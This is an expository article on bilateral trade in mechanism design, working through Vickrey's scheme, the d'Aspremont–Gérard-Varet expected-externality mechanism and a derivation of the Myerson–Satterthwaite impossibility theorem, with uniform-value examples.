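# When Efficient Trade Between One Buyer and One Seller Can Be Implemented: The Myerson–Satterthwaite Conditions

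## The trading problem and what it means to implement a rule

In bilateral trade, one seller owns a single indivisible object, one buyer may want it, and the two try to agree on a price. If each knew what the object was worth to the other, they could trade whenever the buyer valued it more than the seller did, at a price between their two values. Usually they do not know, so the seller has a reason to overstate the object's value and the buyer has a reason to understate it. A sale that would have left both better off can then fall through. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) explains strikes, long lawsuits and other costly disputes as a result of this kind of private information.

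Economists study the problem with mechanism design, the theory of how rules and institutions perform when participants have private information and act in their own interest. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves the best-known result on bilateral trade, which is that under fairly weak conditions, no procedure can bring about every worthwhile sale if the traders take part voluntarily and nobody outside puts in money. The words "procedure", "voluntarily" and "puts in money" each stand for an exact condition, and changing any one of them changes the result.

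### Values, rules and payments

The seller values the object at $s$ and the buyer values it at $b$. These values are independent random variables with prior distributions $F_S$ and $F_B$. Everyone knows the priors, but only the seller knows $s$ and only the buyer knows $b$. The values are also private, meaning that learning the other's value would not change what the object is worth to either trader. The model therefore excludes the sale of a used car whose seller knows about faults that matter to the buyer. Myerson and Satterthwaite assume that each value has a continuous, positive density on an interval. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) allows arbitrary independent priors.

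Both traders are risk neutral. A buyer who gets the object with probability $q$ and pays $p$ on average has the payoff $bq - p$, and a seller who gives it up with probability $q$ and receives $p$ on average has the payoff $p - sq$. Walking away gives either trader a payoff of zero. Since only average payments matter to the traders, replacing a payment that depends on a lottery with its expected value does not change their behaviour.

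In a direct mechanism, each trader separately and confidentially reports a value to a coordinator, who applies fixed rules. The allocation rule $x(s,b)$ is the probability of trade when the reports are $s$ and $b$. The payment rules are $p_B(s,b)$, the amount the buyer pays, and $p_S(s,b)$, the amount the seller receives. These amounts can differ, in which case money leaves the pair or comes in from outside. Either amount may be negative, and the buyer may have to pay even when no sale takes place.

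A trader who decides what to report knows their own value but not the other's. Theorists call this the interim stage. What counts then is the interim trade probability,

$$x_B(b) = \mathbb{E}_s[x(s,b)], \qquad x_S(s) = \mathbb{E}_b[x(s,b)],$$

the chance of a sale that a buyer with value $b$, or a seller with value $s$, expects after averaging over the other side. The gains from trade under a rule are

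$$\mathrm{GFT}(x) = \mathbb{E}[(b-s)\,x(s,b)],$$

the average of $b - s$ over the trades that take place. The efficient rule sets $x(s,b)=1$ when $b>s$ and $x(s,b)=0$ when $b<s$. No rule yields larger gains, and the literature calls its gains the first best.

In the standard example, both values are uniform on $[0,1]$. Under the efficient rule, a buyer with value $b$ trades whenever $s<b$, which happens with probability $b$, so $x_B(b)=b$. For the seller, $x_S(s)=1-s$. The buyer has the higher value half the time, and the difference then averages $1/3$, so the first-best gains are $1/2 \times 1/3 = 1/6$.

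### Honest reports

The allocation rule is the goal and the payments are the instrument. A mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible if each trader maximizes their expected payoff by reporting honestly, provided the other does so too. For all true values $b, s$ and all possible misreports $b', s'$:

$$\mathbb{E}_s[b\,x(s,b)-p_B(s,b)] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_s[b\,x(s,b')-p_B(s,b')],$$

$$\mathbb{E}_b[p_S(s,b)-s\,x(s,b)] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_b[p_S(s',b)-s\,x(s',b)].$$

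Natural-looking mechanisms fail this test. In the uniform example, one such mechanism uses the efficient rule and sets the price halfway between the two reports. A seller whose value is 0 and who reports it truthfully always sells, at an average price of $1/4$. If the seller instead reports $1/3$, the probability of a sale falls to $2/3$, but the average price when a sale occurs is $1/2$, so the expected payoff rises to $1/3$. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, finds the same incentive to misreport when each trader has just two possible values.

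Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility is stricter. Honesty must be best against every report by the other side, with no averaging:

$$b\,x(s,b)-p_B(s,b) \ \ge\ b\,x(s,b')-p_B(s,b'),$$

$$p_S(s,b)-s\,x(s,b) \ \ge\ p_S(s',b)-s\,x(s',b),$$

for all $s, s', b, b'$. A trader in such a mechanism needs no beliefs about the other. A price fixed in advance is the plainest case. With the price at $1/2$, the object changes hands if the seller reports at most $1/2$ and the buyer at least $1/2$, and neither can gain from a lie. It is not efficient, though. In the uniform example a sale happens a quarter of the time with an average gain of $1/2$, so the total is $1/8$, three quarters of the first best.

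According to the appendix to *Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade against a Smooth Adversary* (2026), payments can make honesty a dominant strategy and ensure that neither trader loses by participating in a rule without lotteries exactly when the set of trading pairs is monotone. This means that if a pair of values trades, so does any pair with a lower seller's value or a higher buyer's value.

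### Willing traders and a closed budget

The interim participation constraint is

$$\mathbb{E}_s[b\,x(s,b)-p_B(s,b)] \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } b, \qquad \mathbb{E}_b[p_S(s,b)-s\,x(s,b)] \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } s.$$

In words, a trader who already knows their own value, whatever it is, expects not to lose by taking part. This is stronger than requiring that the traders gain on average before they learn their values, which would be enough if they could sign a binding contract that early. It is weaker than requiring that nobody ever regrets the outcome, since a particular pair of reports may still leave someone worse off. However, Ausubel and colleagues cite a 1991 result by Thomas Gresik that imposing the no-regret requirement instead leaves the set of ex ante efficient trading rules unchanged.

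Budget balance comes in two forms. Expected balance requires that the buyer's payments cover the seller's receipts on average; pointwise balance requires that the two amounts be equal for every pair of reports:

$$\mathbb{E}[p_B(s,b)-p_S(s,b)] \ge 0 \quad \text{(expected)}, \qquad p_B(s,b)=p_S(s,b) \ \text{ for all } s,b \quad \text{(pointwise)}.$$

Pointwise balance looks far more demanding, because expected balance leaves room for a banker who covers shortfalls in some cases and collects surpluses in others. Yet under Bayesian incentive compatibility and interim participation the two conditions admit exactly the same allocation rules. Bei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets*, give a short proof, which for two traders runs as follows. Start from a mechanism with expected balance and hand any average surplus to one trader as a lump sum, which alters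 nobody's incentives. Let $P_B(b)$ be what a buyer with value $b$ now expects to pay and $P_S(s)$ what a seller with value $s$ expects to receive. These have equal averages. Then drop the banker and let the buyer pay the seller directly:

$$t(s,b) = P_B(b) + P_S(s) - \mathbb{E}[P_S(s)].$$

Averaging over $s$ cancels the last two terms, so the buyer still expects to pay $P_B(b)$. Averaging over $b$ cancels the first and last terms, so the seller still expects to receive $P_S(s)$. Every interim payoff is therefore unchanged, and both traders have the same incentives to report honestly and take part.

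The argument relies on independence. If the buyer's value carried information about the seller's, the terms in $s$ would no longer cancel once $b$ was fixed. The argument also requires that payments can go in either direction and that a buyer can pay even without receiving the good. The traders in effect take over the banker's risk, which does not make them worse off because they are risk neutral. *A note on budget balance under interim participation constraints* likewise interprets the equivalence in terms of efficient risk allocation.

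The equivalence does not carry over to dominant strategies. In *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation*, Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues (2012) proved that, with linear utilities and independent one-dimensional private values, every Bayesian incentive-compatible mechanism has a dominant-strategy counterpart with the same interim payoffs and expected surplus. The expected budget is also the same, because it equals the gains from trade minus the two traders' expected payoffs. Requiring dominant strategies therefore does not reduce the gains from trade if the budget only has to balance in expectation. But Liu and colleagues recall a 1987 theorem by Kathleen Hagerty and William Rogerson showing that, for several broad classes of allocation rules, only fixed prices, possibly chosen at random, combine dominant strategies with pointwise balance and no regrets.

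An allocation rule is implementable under a list of constraints if some payments satisfy all of them. The list has to be stated each time, because the efficient rule is implementable under some lists but not others.

### Why direct mechanisms are enough

Real traders haggle and make final offers, but the revelation principle allows theorists to study direct mechanisms, in which traders simply report their values to a coordinator. An equilibrium of a trading procedure is a strategy for each trader that is best given the other's. For any equilibrium of any procedure, a coordinator could ask the traders for their values, work out what each would have done in that equilibrium, and carry out the result. If a trader could gain by lying to the coordinator, they could also have gained in the original procedure by acting as if they had a different value, so the original strategies would not have been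 an equilibrium. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium of the new mechanism, with the same trades and payments. Allan Gibbard formulated a first version of the principle in 1973, and several economists, including Myerson, independently extended it to Bayesian equilibrium later in the decade.

A game studied by Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson illustrates this translation. Each trader names a price, and if the buyer's is higher they trade at the midpoint. With uniform values there is an equilibrium in which the seller asks for $\tfrac{2}{3}s+\tfrac{1}{4}$ and the buyer offers $\tfrac{2}{3}b+\tfrac{1}{12}$, so the traders generally do not name their true values. In the equivalent direct mechanism, which Myerson and Satterthwaite write out, the object changes hands when $b$ exceeds $s$ by at least $1/4$, at the price $(s+b+\tfrac{1}{2})/3$. This price formula already accounts for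 the traders' misstatements in the original game, so they have no reason to misreport their values. Honesty is optimal only in the Bayesian sense, because a seller with value 0 who knew that the buyer's value was 1 would receive $1/2$ by telling the truth and $3/4$ by claiming a value of $3/4$.

Because the translation preserves interim payoffs and payments, a procedure that traders join willingly and that needs no subsidy becomes a direct mechanism with the same properties. If no direct mechanism meets the constraints for some allocation rule, no equilibrium of any such procedure can produce that rule. In the uniform example, Myerson and Satterthwaite conclude that their bound holds "no matter what the rules of their bargaining game might be", as long as either trader could refuse to take part. The argument also covers bargaining with delay. Ausubel and colleagues point out that if both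 traders discount the future at the same rate $r$, a sale at time $t$ is worth the same as an immediate sale with probability $e^{-rt}$, so delay enters the analysis as a lower chance of trade.

The principle does not determine which equilibrium people will play. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) notes that the Chatterjee–Samuelson game has infinitely many other equilibria, some with no gains from trade. This is a reason for caution about positive results, since the good equilibrium may not be the one that occurs. It does not weaken an impossibility result, which covers every equilibrium.

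### Three questions about the efficient rule

It is common to hear that private information makes efficient trade impossible. That statement runs together three questions with different answers.

Payments can make the efficient rule incentive compatible, even in dominant strategies. William Vickrey introduced the idea in 1961, and Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed it in the early 1970s.

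Efficient trade can also be implemented with a balanced budget, depending on the type of incentive compatibility required. In 1979, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed how to do this with a mechanism that makes honesty optimal on average over the other trader's values. Vickrey also showed that it is impossible in general with dominant strategies.

The 1983 theorem shows that the traders usually cannot achieve efficient trade with a balanced budget and willing participation once they know their own values, even if honesty need only be optimal on average. The exception is when the buyer's lowest possible value is at least as high as the seller's highest. Any fixed price between the two is then acceptable to both traders, and every sale goes through. The problem arises when the traders cannot be sure that there is anything to gain from a sale.

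## Efficient trade without one of the constraints, 1961 to 1979

Between 1961 and 1979, economists found two ways to bring about every worthwhile sale between traders who report their values honestly. One requires outside money, and the other requires that traders cannot refuse to take part. Both link each trader's payoff to the total gains from trade, so a lie that prevents a worthwhile sale or causes a bad one also hurts the liar.

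### Vickrey's marketing agency

Vickrey's 1961 paper, *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, took up A. P. Lerner's suggestion that a state agency might correct markets with too few buyers or sellers. Vickrey imagined a public agency that handles every sale of some commodity. The agency could announce the competitive price and let everyone trade, but to find that price it would have to rely mostly on reports from the traders, who can gain by distorting them. Vickrey therefore made each trader's terms depend on what the others report. For each unit, a seller receives the price the market would have reached had that seller stopped supplying at that unit. Buyers pay according to the same principle.

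With one seller, one buyer and one object, the scheme transfers the object to the buyer if $b > s$. The buyer then pays $s$ and the seller receives $b$. If there is no sale, nobody pays anything.

Honest reporting is a dominant strategy because neither trader's report affects the price that trader faces. The buyer pays $s$ if trade occurs, and the buyer's report determines only whether it does. Overstating $b$ can only lead the buyer to purchase at a price above the true value, and understating it can only lead the buyer to miss a purchase at a price below that value. The same reasoning applies to the seller, who faces the price $b$.

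The agency pays out $b$ and collects $s$, so on every sale it loses $b-s$, which equals the gain from the sale. In the uniform example, its expected loss is $1/6$, equal to the expected first-best gains. A buyer with value $b$ expects a payoff of $b^2/2$ and a seller with value $s$ expects $(1-s)^2/2$, each of which averages $1/6$. The traders' combined expected payoff is therefore $1/3$, half of which comes from the agency and the rest from trade.

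Vickrey called the deficit the scheme's "basic drawback". Taxes to cover it have costs of their own, and he thought it highly doubtful that carrying out the scheme in full could ever be justified. He also assumed that traders do not collude, which matters a great deal when there are only two of them. If the buyer claims a value of 1 and the seller claims 0, the buyer gets the object for nothing and the seller receives 1, whatever the object is worth to either. Neither could do better by telling the truth while the other lies, so this pair of lies is also an equilibrium.

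Vickrey saw no way to cut the cost without either relying on outside information about the right price or giving traders a reason to lie again. Both problems appear in the uniform example, where the fixed price relies on outside knowledge of where the values fall and the midpoint price gives the seller a reason to exaggerate.

### Charging the traders for the deficit

Clarke and Groves arrived at the same idea in the early 1970s while studying public goods. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, economists before 1970 generally believed that people would never reveal what a public good was worth to them, so the result came as a surprise. In the simplest case, a community builds a bridge if the reported benefits exceed the cost, and each person pays the cost minus the benefits that everyone else reports. A sale can be treated as a project that costs nothing to carry out and is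 worth $b$ to the buyer and $-s$ to the seller. The buyer therefore pays $s$ and the seller pays $-b$ (that is, receives $b$), as in Vickrey's scheme.

Groves's version allows an extra charge that depends only on the other person's report. Since a trader cannot influence this charge, honesty remains a dominant strategy. For two traders the payments become

$$p_B(s,b) = s\,x(s,b) + h_B(s), \qquad p_S(s,b) = b\,x(s,b) - h_S(b),$$

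where $x$ is the efficient rule and $h_B$ and $h_S$ are any functions. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, gives the general formula and notes that, if the range of possible preferences is rich enough, no other payments make honesty dominant under an efficient rule. This holds for two traders whose values can lie anywhere in $[0,1]$.

The extra charges can cover the deficit on average. In the uniform example, a flat fee of $1/12$ from each trader raises the missing $1/6$. But a buyer whose value is close to zero almost never trades and just loses the fee. Varying the charge with the other trader's report does not help, because a buyer with value 0 never buys and so will join only if the average of $h_B$ is zero or less. Likewise, a seller with value 1 will join only if the average of $h_S$ is zero or less. So if participation is voluntary, every mechanism of this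 form has an expected deficit of at least $1/6$.

Balancing the money for every pair of reports is impossible even if participation is compulsory. It would require $p_B = p_S$ throughout, and hence

$$h_B(s) + h_S(b) = (b-s)\,x(s,b).$$

The left side is a term in $s$ plus a term in $b$, but the gains from trade cannot be written as such a sum. For example, the seller's value might be 0.2 or 0.6, and the buyer's 0.4 or 0.8. Pairing 0.2 with 0.4 and 0.6 with 0.8 gives gains of 0.2 each, or 0.4 in total. Pairing 0.2 with 0.8 and 0.6 with 0.4 gives gains of 0.6 and 0, or 0.6 in total. Both totals would have to equal the sum of the same four terms, so no functions $h_B$ and $h_S$ can satisfy the equation. A large enough fee would prevent any deficit, but the traders would then lose the surplus to an outsider.

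Myerson and Satterthwaite credit Vickrey with showing that dominant-strategy honesty, efficiency and freedom from subsidy conflict in general. Vickrey himself wrote only that "it seems" no cheaper variant works. For general proofs that the budget cannot balance, d'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet (2004), in *Balanced Bayesian Mechanisms*, cite Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont (1979) and Mark Walker (1980). Leonid Hurwicz had already proved a related result in 1972, that no mechanism in a standard exchange economy can reach fully efficient outcomes if it makes honesty dominant and leaves nobody worse off for taking part. Anyone who wanted a balanced budget therefore had to require a weaker kind of honesty.

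### Paying for the expected effect on the other trader

The weaker requirement was that honesty be optimal on average. In *Incentives and Incomplete Information* (1979), d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet showed that, when beliefs are independent, an efficient rule can meet this requirement and balance the budget for every set of reports. Kenneth Arrow independently constructed a similar mechanism and published it the same year.

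In Vickrey's scheme, the buyer pays for the actual effect of the purchase on the seller, which depends on the seller's report. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet instead charged the buyer for the expected effect, averaged over the seller's possible values. This payment depends only on the buyer's report, so giving it to the seller doesn't change the seller's incentives. Likewise, the seller's reward for the buyer's expected benefit depends only on the seller's report, so the buyer can pay it. Economists call this the expected-externality mechanism. With more than two participants, the others share the cost of each person's reward equally.

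In the uniform example, a buyer who reports $b$ takes the object from the seller with probability $b$, and when this happens it is worth $b/2$ to the seller on average. The expected cost to the seller is $b^2/2$, which the buyer pays. A seller who reports $s$ hands over the object with probability $1-s$, and when this happens it is worth $(1+s)/2$ to the buyer on average. The expected benefit to the buyer is $(1-s^2)/2$, which the buyer also pays. The total payment from buyer to seller is

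$$t(s,b) = \frac{b^2}{2} + \frac{1-s^2}{2}.$$

The buyer owes this amount whether or not a sale takes place. No third party is involved, so the budget balances for every pair of reports.

To check the buyer's incentives, suppose a buyer with value $b$ reports $b'$. The buyer gets the object with probability $b'$ and expects to pay $b'^2/2$ plus the average of $(1-s^2)/2$, which is $1/3$. The expected payoff is $b\,b' - b'^2/2 - 1/3$, which is largest at $b' = b$. A seller with value $s$ who reports $s'$ expects $(1-s'^2)/2 - s(1-s') + 1/6$, which is largest at $s' = s$. Honest traders therefore have the interim payoffs

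$$\frac{b^2}{2} - \frac13 \quad \text{(buyer)}, \qquad \frac{(1-s)^2}{2} + \frac16 \quad \text{(seller)}.$$

Honest reporting is no longer a dominant strategy. A seller with value 0.4 who knew the buyer's value was 0.5 would do better to report 0. The sale would go through either way, but reporting 0 would raise the seller's receipts by 0.08. The mechanism works only if each trader is uncertain about the other's value and holds the beliefs the designer used to calculate the payments.

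### Who would stay away

A buyer with value 0 never gets the object and expects to lose $1/3$, while a seller with value 1, the least favourably placed, expects to gain $1/6$. The seller can even out this division by paying the buyer a lump sum of $1/4$ regardless of the reports. The buyer's interim payoff becomes $b^2/2 - 1/12$ and the seller's $(1-s)^2/2 - 1/12$.

The terms are now symmetric, but the worst-placed trader on each side expects to lose $1/12$. Buyers with values below $\sqrt{1/6}$, about 0.41, would rather not take part, and neither would sellers with values above about 0.59. No other lump sum can satisfy both sides, because the expected payoffs of the two worst-placed traders always add up to $-1/6$. The mechanism also can't continue unchanged without the traders who leave, because its payments are calculated for the full range of values.

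Traders who commit before learning their values would not have this objection. With the lump sum of $1/4$, each side's payoff averages $1/12$ over its possible values, so both would sign. D'Aspremont and colleagues point to contracts of this kind, in which the parties have the same information when they sign and acquire private information later. Their examples include agreements to reduce pollution, joint research ventures and contracts between a firm and its suppliers.

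Sometimes a community can compel its members to take part. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the example of English villages, which did not need unanimous consent to enclose fields or drain marshland and did so much earlier than French villages, which needed it. The Academy offers this as a partial explanation of why English agriculture became more productive between 1600 and 1800. A private sale usually involves neither an early contract nor compulsion. The owner of a house already knows what it is worth to them when a buyer appears, and either party can walk away.

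### How exact balance comes from average balance

If Vickrey's agency charges each trader a flat fee of $1/12$, the buyer's expected payoff is $b^2/2 - 1/12$ and the seller's is $(1-s)^2/2 - 1/12$, the same as in the 1979 expected-externality mechanism with the lump sum. The agency then breaks even on average but loses money on some pairs of reports and makes money on others, whereas the 1979 mechanism breaks even on every pair.

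Because the values are independent, the formula that turns expected balance into pointwise balance applies here: the buyer's expected payment, plus the seller's expected receipt, minus their common mean. Under Vickrey's scheme with the fees, a buyer with value $b$ expects to pay $b^2/2 + 1/12$ and a seller with value $s$ expects to receive $(1-s^2)/2 - 1/12$. Both average $1/4$, so the formula gives

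$$t(s,b) = \left(\frac{b^2}{2}+\frac1{12}\right) + \left(\frac{1-s^2}{2}-\frac1{12}\right) - \frac14 = \frac14 + \frac{b^2-s^2}{2}.$$

This is the expected-externality payment minus the lump sum of $1/4$, and it leaves the agency with nothing to do.

D'Aspremont and colleagues balance the money in another way. One participant covers whatever deficit arises, and the others pay that participant the deficit to be expected given the participant's own report. Suppose the seller takes this role in Vickrey's scheme without the fees. The seller hands back $b-s$ on each sale and so keeps only $s$. In return, the buyer always pays an extra $(1-s)^2/2$, the deficit expected when the seller reports $s$. The total payment is

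$$t(s,b) = s\,x(s,b) + \frac{(1-s)^2}{2}.$$

The buyer cannot influence the extra charge, so honesty remains a dominant strategy for the buyer. The seller in effect names a price, and would normally name one above $s$. But the extra charge shrinks as the seller's reported value rises, which makes honesty optimal on average. Every seller now takes part willingly, since the seller's interim payoff is $(1-s)^2/2$. The buyer's is $b^2/2 - 1/6$, so a buyer with value 0 expects to lose the full $1/6$.

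The 2004 article states its results for three or more participants with finitely many types, but this construction also works for two traders with independent values. Under the article's condition, every incentive-compatible mechanism for two participants can be rebalanced this way if and only if their values are independent. Correlated values require other methods.

### The question left open in 1979

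In *On Bayesian Incentive Compatible Mechanisms*, a book chapter also from 1979, D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet considered both the interim participation constraint and the stronger requirement that nobody ever regret the outcome. In a numerical example with two players, a decision creates a joint gain of 40, but after the payments one player has $-13$ and the other 53. They concluded that one should not generally expect the stronger requirement to hold. About the interim constraint, they wrote that "it is even difficult to make some conjecture".

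They did find a sufficient condition for the stronger requirement. Let $v$ be the joint gain, and let $v_B$ and $v_S$ be the gains that the buyer and the seller expect given their own values. Their mechanism gives the buyer $\tfrac12 v + \tfrac12(v_B - v_S)$ and the seller $\tfrac12 v - \tfrac12(v_B - v_S)$. The two split the actual gain equally, and then the trader who expected less pays the other trader half the difference between $v_B$ and $v_S$. Neither trader ever loses if $v$ is always at least that difference. This holds, for instance, when the buyer's value lies between 10 and 11 and the seller's between 0 and 1, because every sale creates a gain of at least 9 and the expectations differ by at most 1.

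In the standard example, where both values are uniform on $[0,1]$, the condition fails. A buyer with value 0.2 and a seller with value 0.9 cannot gain by trading, so $v = 0$. But $v_B = 0.02$ and $v_S = 0.005$, so the seller must pay the buyer 0.0075 even though they do not trade. Averaged over the other trader's values, the payoffs are again $b^2/2 - 1/12$ for the buyer and $(1-s)^2/2 - 1/12$ for the seller, so the same buyers and sellers would stay away.

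The chapter also describes all the efficient, balanced mechanisms that make honesty optimal on average, but only for decisions that vary smoothly with the reports. This excludes the sale of a single object, where the efficient rule switches from no sale to a sale as $b$ passes $s$. Laffont and Eric Maskin had shown that efficiency and voluntary participation may be incompatible in a very general class of public-goods problems. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that this result also relies on a smoothness assumption that does not hold for the sale of one object.

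By 1979, economists could combine efficient trade with any two of honesty, a balanced budget and voluntary participation. Vickrey's scheme does not balance the budget, and the expected-externality mechanism does not ensure voluntary participation. If traders told the truth even when lying would benefit them, any price between their values would satisfy the other two requirements. Nobody had yet settled whether other payments for a single object could achieve all three.

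## The 1983 theorem: the exact conditions and why efficient trade fails them

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no payments can achieve all three if the ranges of the two traders' possible values overlap. They found conditions on the allocation rule and the priors that determine whether any suitable payments exist, then showed that the efficient rule fails them in that case.

### The three conditions

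Suppose the seller's value lies between $\underline{s}$ and $\bar{s}$ and the buyer's between $\underline{b}$ and $\bar{b}$, with densities $f_S$ and $f_B$ that are continuous and positive over these ranges. According to Theorem 1 of the 1983 paper, an allocation rule $x$ is implementable with Bayesian incentive compatibility, interim participation and a balanced budget if and only if

1. $x_B(b)$ is weakly increasing in $b$,
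2. $x_S(s)$ is weakly decreasing in $s$, and
3. $\Lambda(x) \ge 0$, where

$$\Lambda(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[x(s,b)\left\{(b-s) - \frac{F_S(s)}{f_S(s)} - \frac{1-F_B(b)}{f_B(b)}\right\}\right].$$

The first condition means a buyer who values the object more must have at least as good a chance of getting it. The second means a seller who values it more must be no more likely to sell it. The third concerns the budget surplus, $\Lambda(x)$, which is the most an outsider could expect to keep from running the rule if both traders report honestly and take part willingly. If $\Lambda(x)$ is negative, the outsider has to put money in.

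The first two conditions restrict only the interim probabilities, so a rule can meet them and still look odd for particular pairs of values. In the standard example, where both values are uniform on $[0,1]$, one such rule transfers the object exactly when $b$ exceeds $s$ by less than $1/2$. A seller with value 0.2 then sells to a buyer with value 0.6 but not to one with value 0.9. The rule still meets the first two conditions, because $x_B(b)$ is the smaller of $b$ and $1/2$, which never falls as $b$ rises, and $x_S(s)$ is the smaller of $1-s$ and $1/2$, which never rises with $s$. It fails the third condition.

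### Why every implementable rule meets them

Let $P_B(b)$ and $P_S(s)$ again be an honest buyer's expected payment and an honest seller's expected receipt. Their interim payoffs are

$$U_B(b) = b\,x_B(b) - P_B(b), \qquad U_S(s) = P_S(s) - s\,x_S(s).$$

A buyer with value $b$ who reports $b'$ gets the same chance of trade and makes the same expected payment as an honest buyer with value $b'$. The only difference between them is that the object is worth $b - b'$ more to the first buyer. Honesty therefore requires

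$$U_B(b) \ge U_B(b') + (b-b')\,x_B(b').$$

A buyer with value $b'$ must also have no reason to report $b$, which gives the same inequality with $b$ and $b'$ exchanged. Putting the two together,

$$(b-b')\,x_B(b) \ \ge\ U_B(b)-U_B(b') \ \ge\ (b-b')\,x_B(b').$$

If $b > b'$, the outer terms imply $x_B(b) \ge x_B(b')$, which is the first condition. The same steps for the seller give the second condition, with the inequality reversed because the seller gives up the object.

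The double inequality also fixes how quickly a buyer's payoff rises with their value. Under the efficient rule in the uniform example, $x_B(b) = b$, so the payoffs of buyers with values 0.50 and 0.51 must differ by at least 0.0050 and at most 0.0051. As the two values move closer together the bounds meet, and the slope of $U_B$ at $b$ equals $x_B(b)$ at almost every $b$. Adding up the slopes gives

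$$U_B(b) = U_B(\underline{b}) + \int_{\underline{b}}^{b} x_B(t)\,dt, \qquad U_S(s) = U_S(\bar{s}) + \int_{s}^{\bar{s}} x_S(t)\,dt.$$

The integrals are the traders' information rents. They depend only on the allocation rule, so a designer who has chosen $x$ can change the payoffs only by adding a constant to all the buyer's payoffs or to all the seller's. Pommey's *A Short Introduction to Mechanism Design* derives the same formula for any number of participants and uses it to prove the revenue equivalence theorem. If two mechanisms give a participant the same interim chances of getting the object, the participant's expected payments in the two mechanisms differ only by a constant. First-price and second-price auctions therefore raise the same average revenue.

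By the payoff formulas, $U_B$ rises with $b$ and $U_S$ falls with $s$. The buyer with the lowest possible value and the seller with the highest therefore gain the least from taking part, so everyone will take part if these two do.

The next step is to average the rents. A buyer's rent adds up $x_B(t)$ over all values $t$ below their own, so $x_B(t)$ counts towards the rent of every buyer whose value exceeds $t$. The probability of such a buyer is $1-F_B(t)$. Likewise, $x_S(t)$ counts towards the rent of every seller whose value is below $t$, and the probability of such a seller is $F_S(t)$. Exchanging the order of integration in this way gives the average rents

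$$\int_{\underline{b}}^{\bar{b}} (1-F_B(t))\,x_B(t)\,dt \quad \text{(buyer)}, \qquad \int_{\underline{s}}^{\bar{s}} F_S(t)\,x_S(t)\,dt \quad \text{(seller)}.$$

All the gains from trade go to the buyer, the seller or an outsider. Let $R = \mathbb{E}[p_B - p_S]$ be the outsider's expected takings, which are negative if the outsider subsidizes the trade. Then $\mathrm{GFT}(x) = \mathbb{E}[U_B(b)] + \mathbb{E}[U_S(s)] + R$, and substituting the rents gives

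$$R + U_B(\underline{b}) + U_S(\bar{s}) = \mathrm{GFT}(x) - \int_{\underline{b}}^{\bar{b}} (1-F_B(t))\,x_B(t)\,dt - \int_{\underline{s}}^{\bar{s}} F_S(t)\,x_S(t)\,dt.$$

The right-hand side equals $\Lambda(x)$. Multiplying and dividing each integrand by the density turns the integrals into expectations over $b$ and $s$, which is the form used in the theorem. A mechanism that needs no subsidy has $R \ge 0$, and voluntary participation makes the other two terms on the left nonnegative. Hence $\Lambda(x) \ge 0$.

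This equation holds for every incentive-compatible mechanism with allocation rule $x$, whatever its payments. If $\Lambda(x)$ is negative, changing the payments can only change who bears the shortfall.

### Virtual values

The expression inside $\Lambda(x)$ is the difference between two virtual values,

$$b - \frac{1-F_B(b)}{f_B(b)} \quad \text{(buyer)}, \qquad s + \frac{F_S(s)}{f_S(s)} \quad \text{(seller)}.$$

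Each corrects a trader's value for the rents that trading with that type creates. In the uniform example they are $2b-1$ and $2s$.

The correction for the buyer comes from the rent that the designer must leave to buyers with higher values. Suppose the designer raises the chance of getting the object by a small amount $\varepsilon$ for buyers with values between 0.60 and 0.61. These are 1% of buyers, so expected sales rise by $0.01\varepsilon$, and each additional sale is worth about 0.6 to the buyer. But any buyer with a higher value could pose as one of them, and to prevent this the designer must raise each such buyer's payoff by $0.01\varepsilon$. About 40% of buyers have higher values, so the average rent rises by about $0.4 \times 0.01\varepsilon$, or 0.4 per additional sale. The designer can collect the remaining 0.2, which is the virtual value $2 \times 0.6 - 1$.

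Similarly, the seller's virtual value exceeds $s$ because buying more often from sellers with value $s$ raises the rent of every seller with a lower value, who could claim to have value $s$.

A sale can therefore benefit the traders and still reduce the budget surplus. In the uniform example, if $b = 0.8$ and $s = 0.5$, the sale creates a gain of 0.3. But the buyer's virtual value is 0.6 and the seller's is 1.0, so including this pair in the rule reduces the surplus by 0.4 per sale. In this example, a sale adds to the surplus only if $b$ exceeds $s$ by more than $1/2$.

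### Payments that work

The conditions are also sufficient. Given a rule that meets all three, set the payoff of the lowest-value buyer to zero and give the whole surplus $\Lambda(x)$ to the seller as a lump sum. The rent formulas then determine the expected payments:

$$P_B(b) = b\,x_B(b) - \int_{\underline{b}}^{b} x_B(t)\,dt, \qquad P_S(s) = s\,x_S(s) + \int_{s}^{\bar{s}} x_S(t)\,dt + \Lambda(x).$$

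These have equal averages, because the outsider's average takings are $\Lambda(x)$ minus the payoffs of the two worst-placed types, 0 and $\Lambda(x)$, and so are zero. The traders then need no outsider, because the buyer can pay the seller directly using $P_B(b) + P_S(s) - \mathbb{E}[P_S(s)]$, the formula that turns expected balance into pointwise balance. This is the payment rule in the 1983 paper, written in a different form.

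Honesty is optimal under it. By reporting $b'$, a buyer with value $b$ would get $U_B(b') + (b-b')\,x_B(b')$, which falls short of the honest payoff by

$$\int_{b'}^{b} \left[x_B(t) - x_B(b')\right]dt.$$

If $b > b'$, the bracket is never negative, because $x_B$ is increasing. If $b < b'$, the bracket is never positive, but the integral runs from a larger value to a smaller one, so the integral is again at least zero. The argument for the seller is the same. Both traders take part, since the worst-placed buyer gets zero and the worst-placed seller gets $\Lambda(x) \ge 0$.

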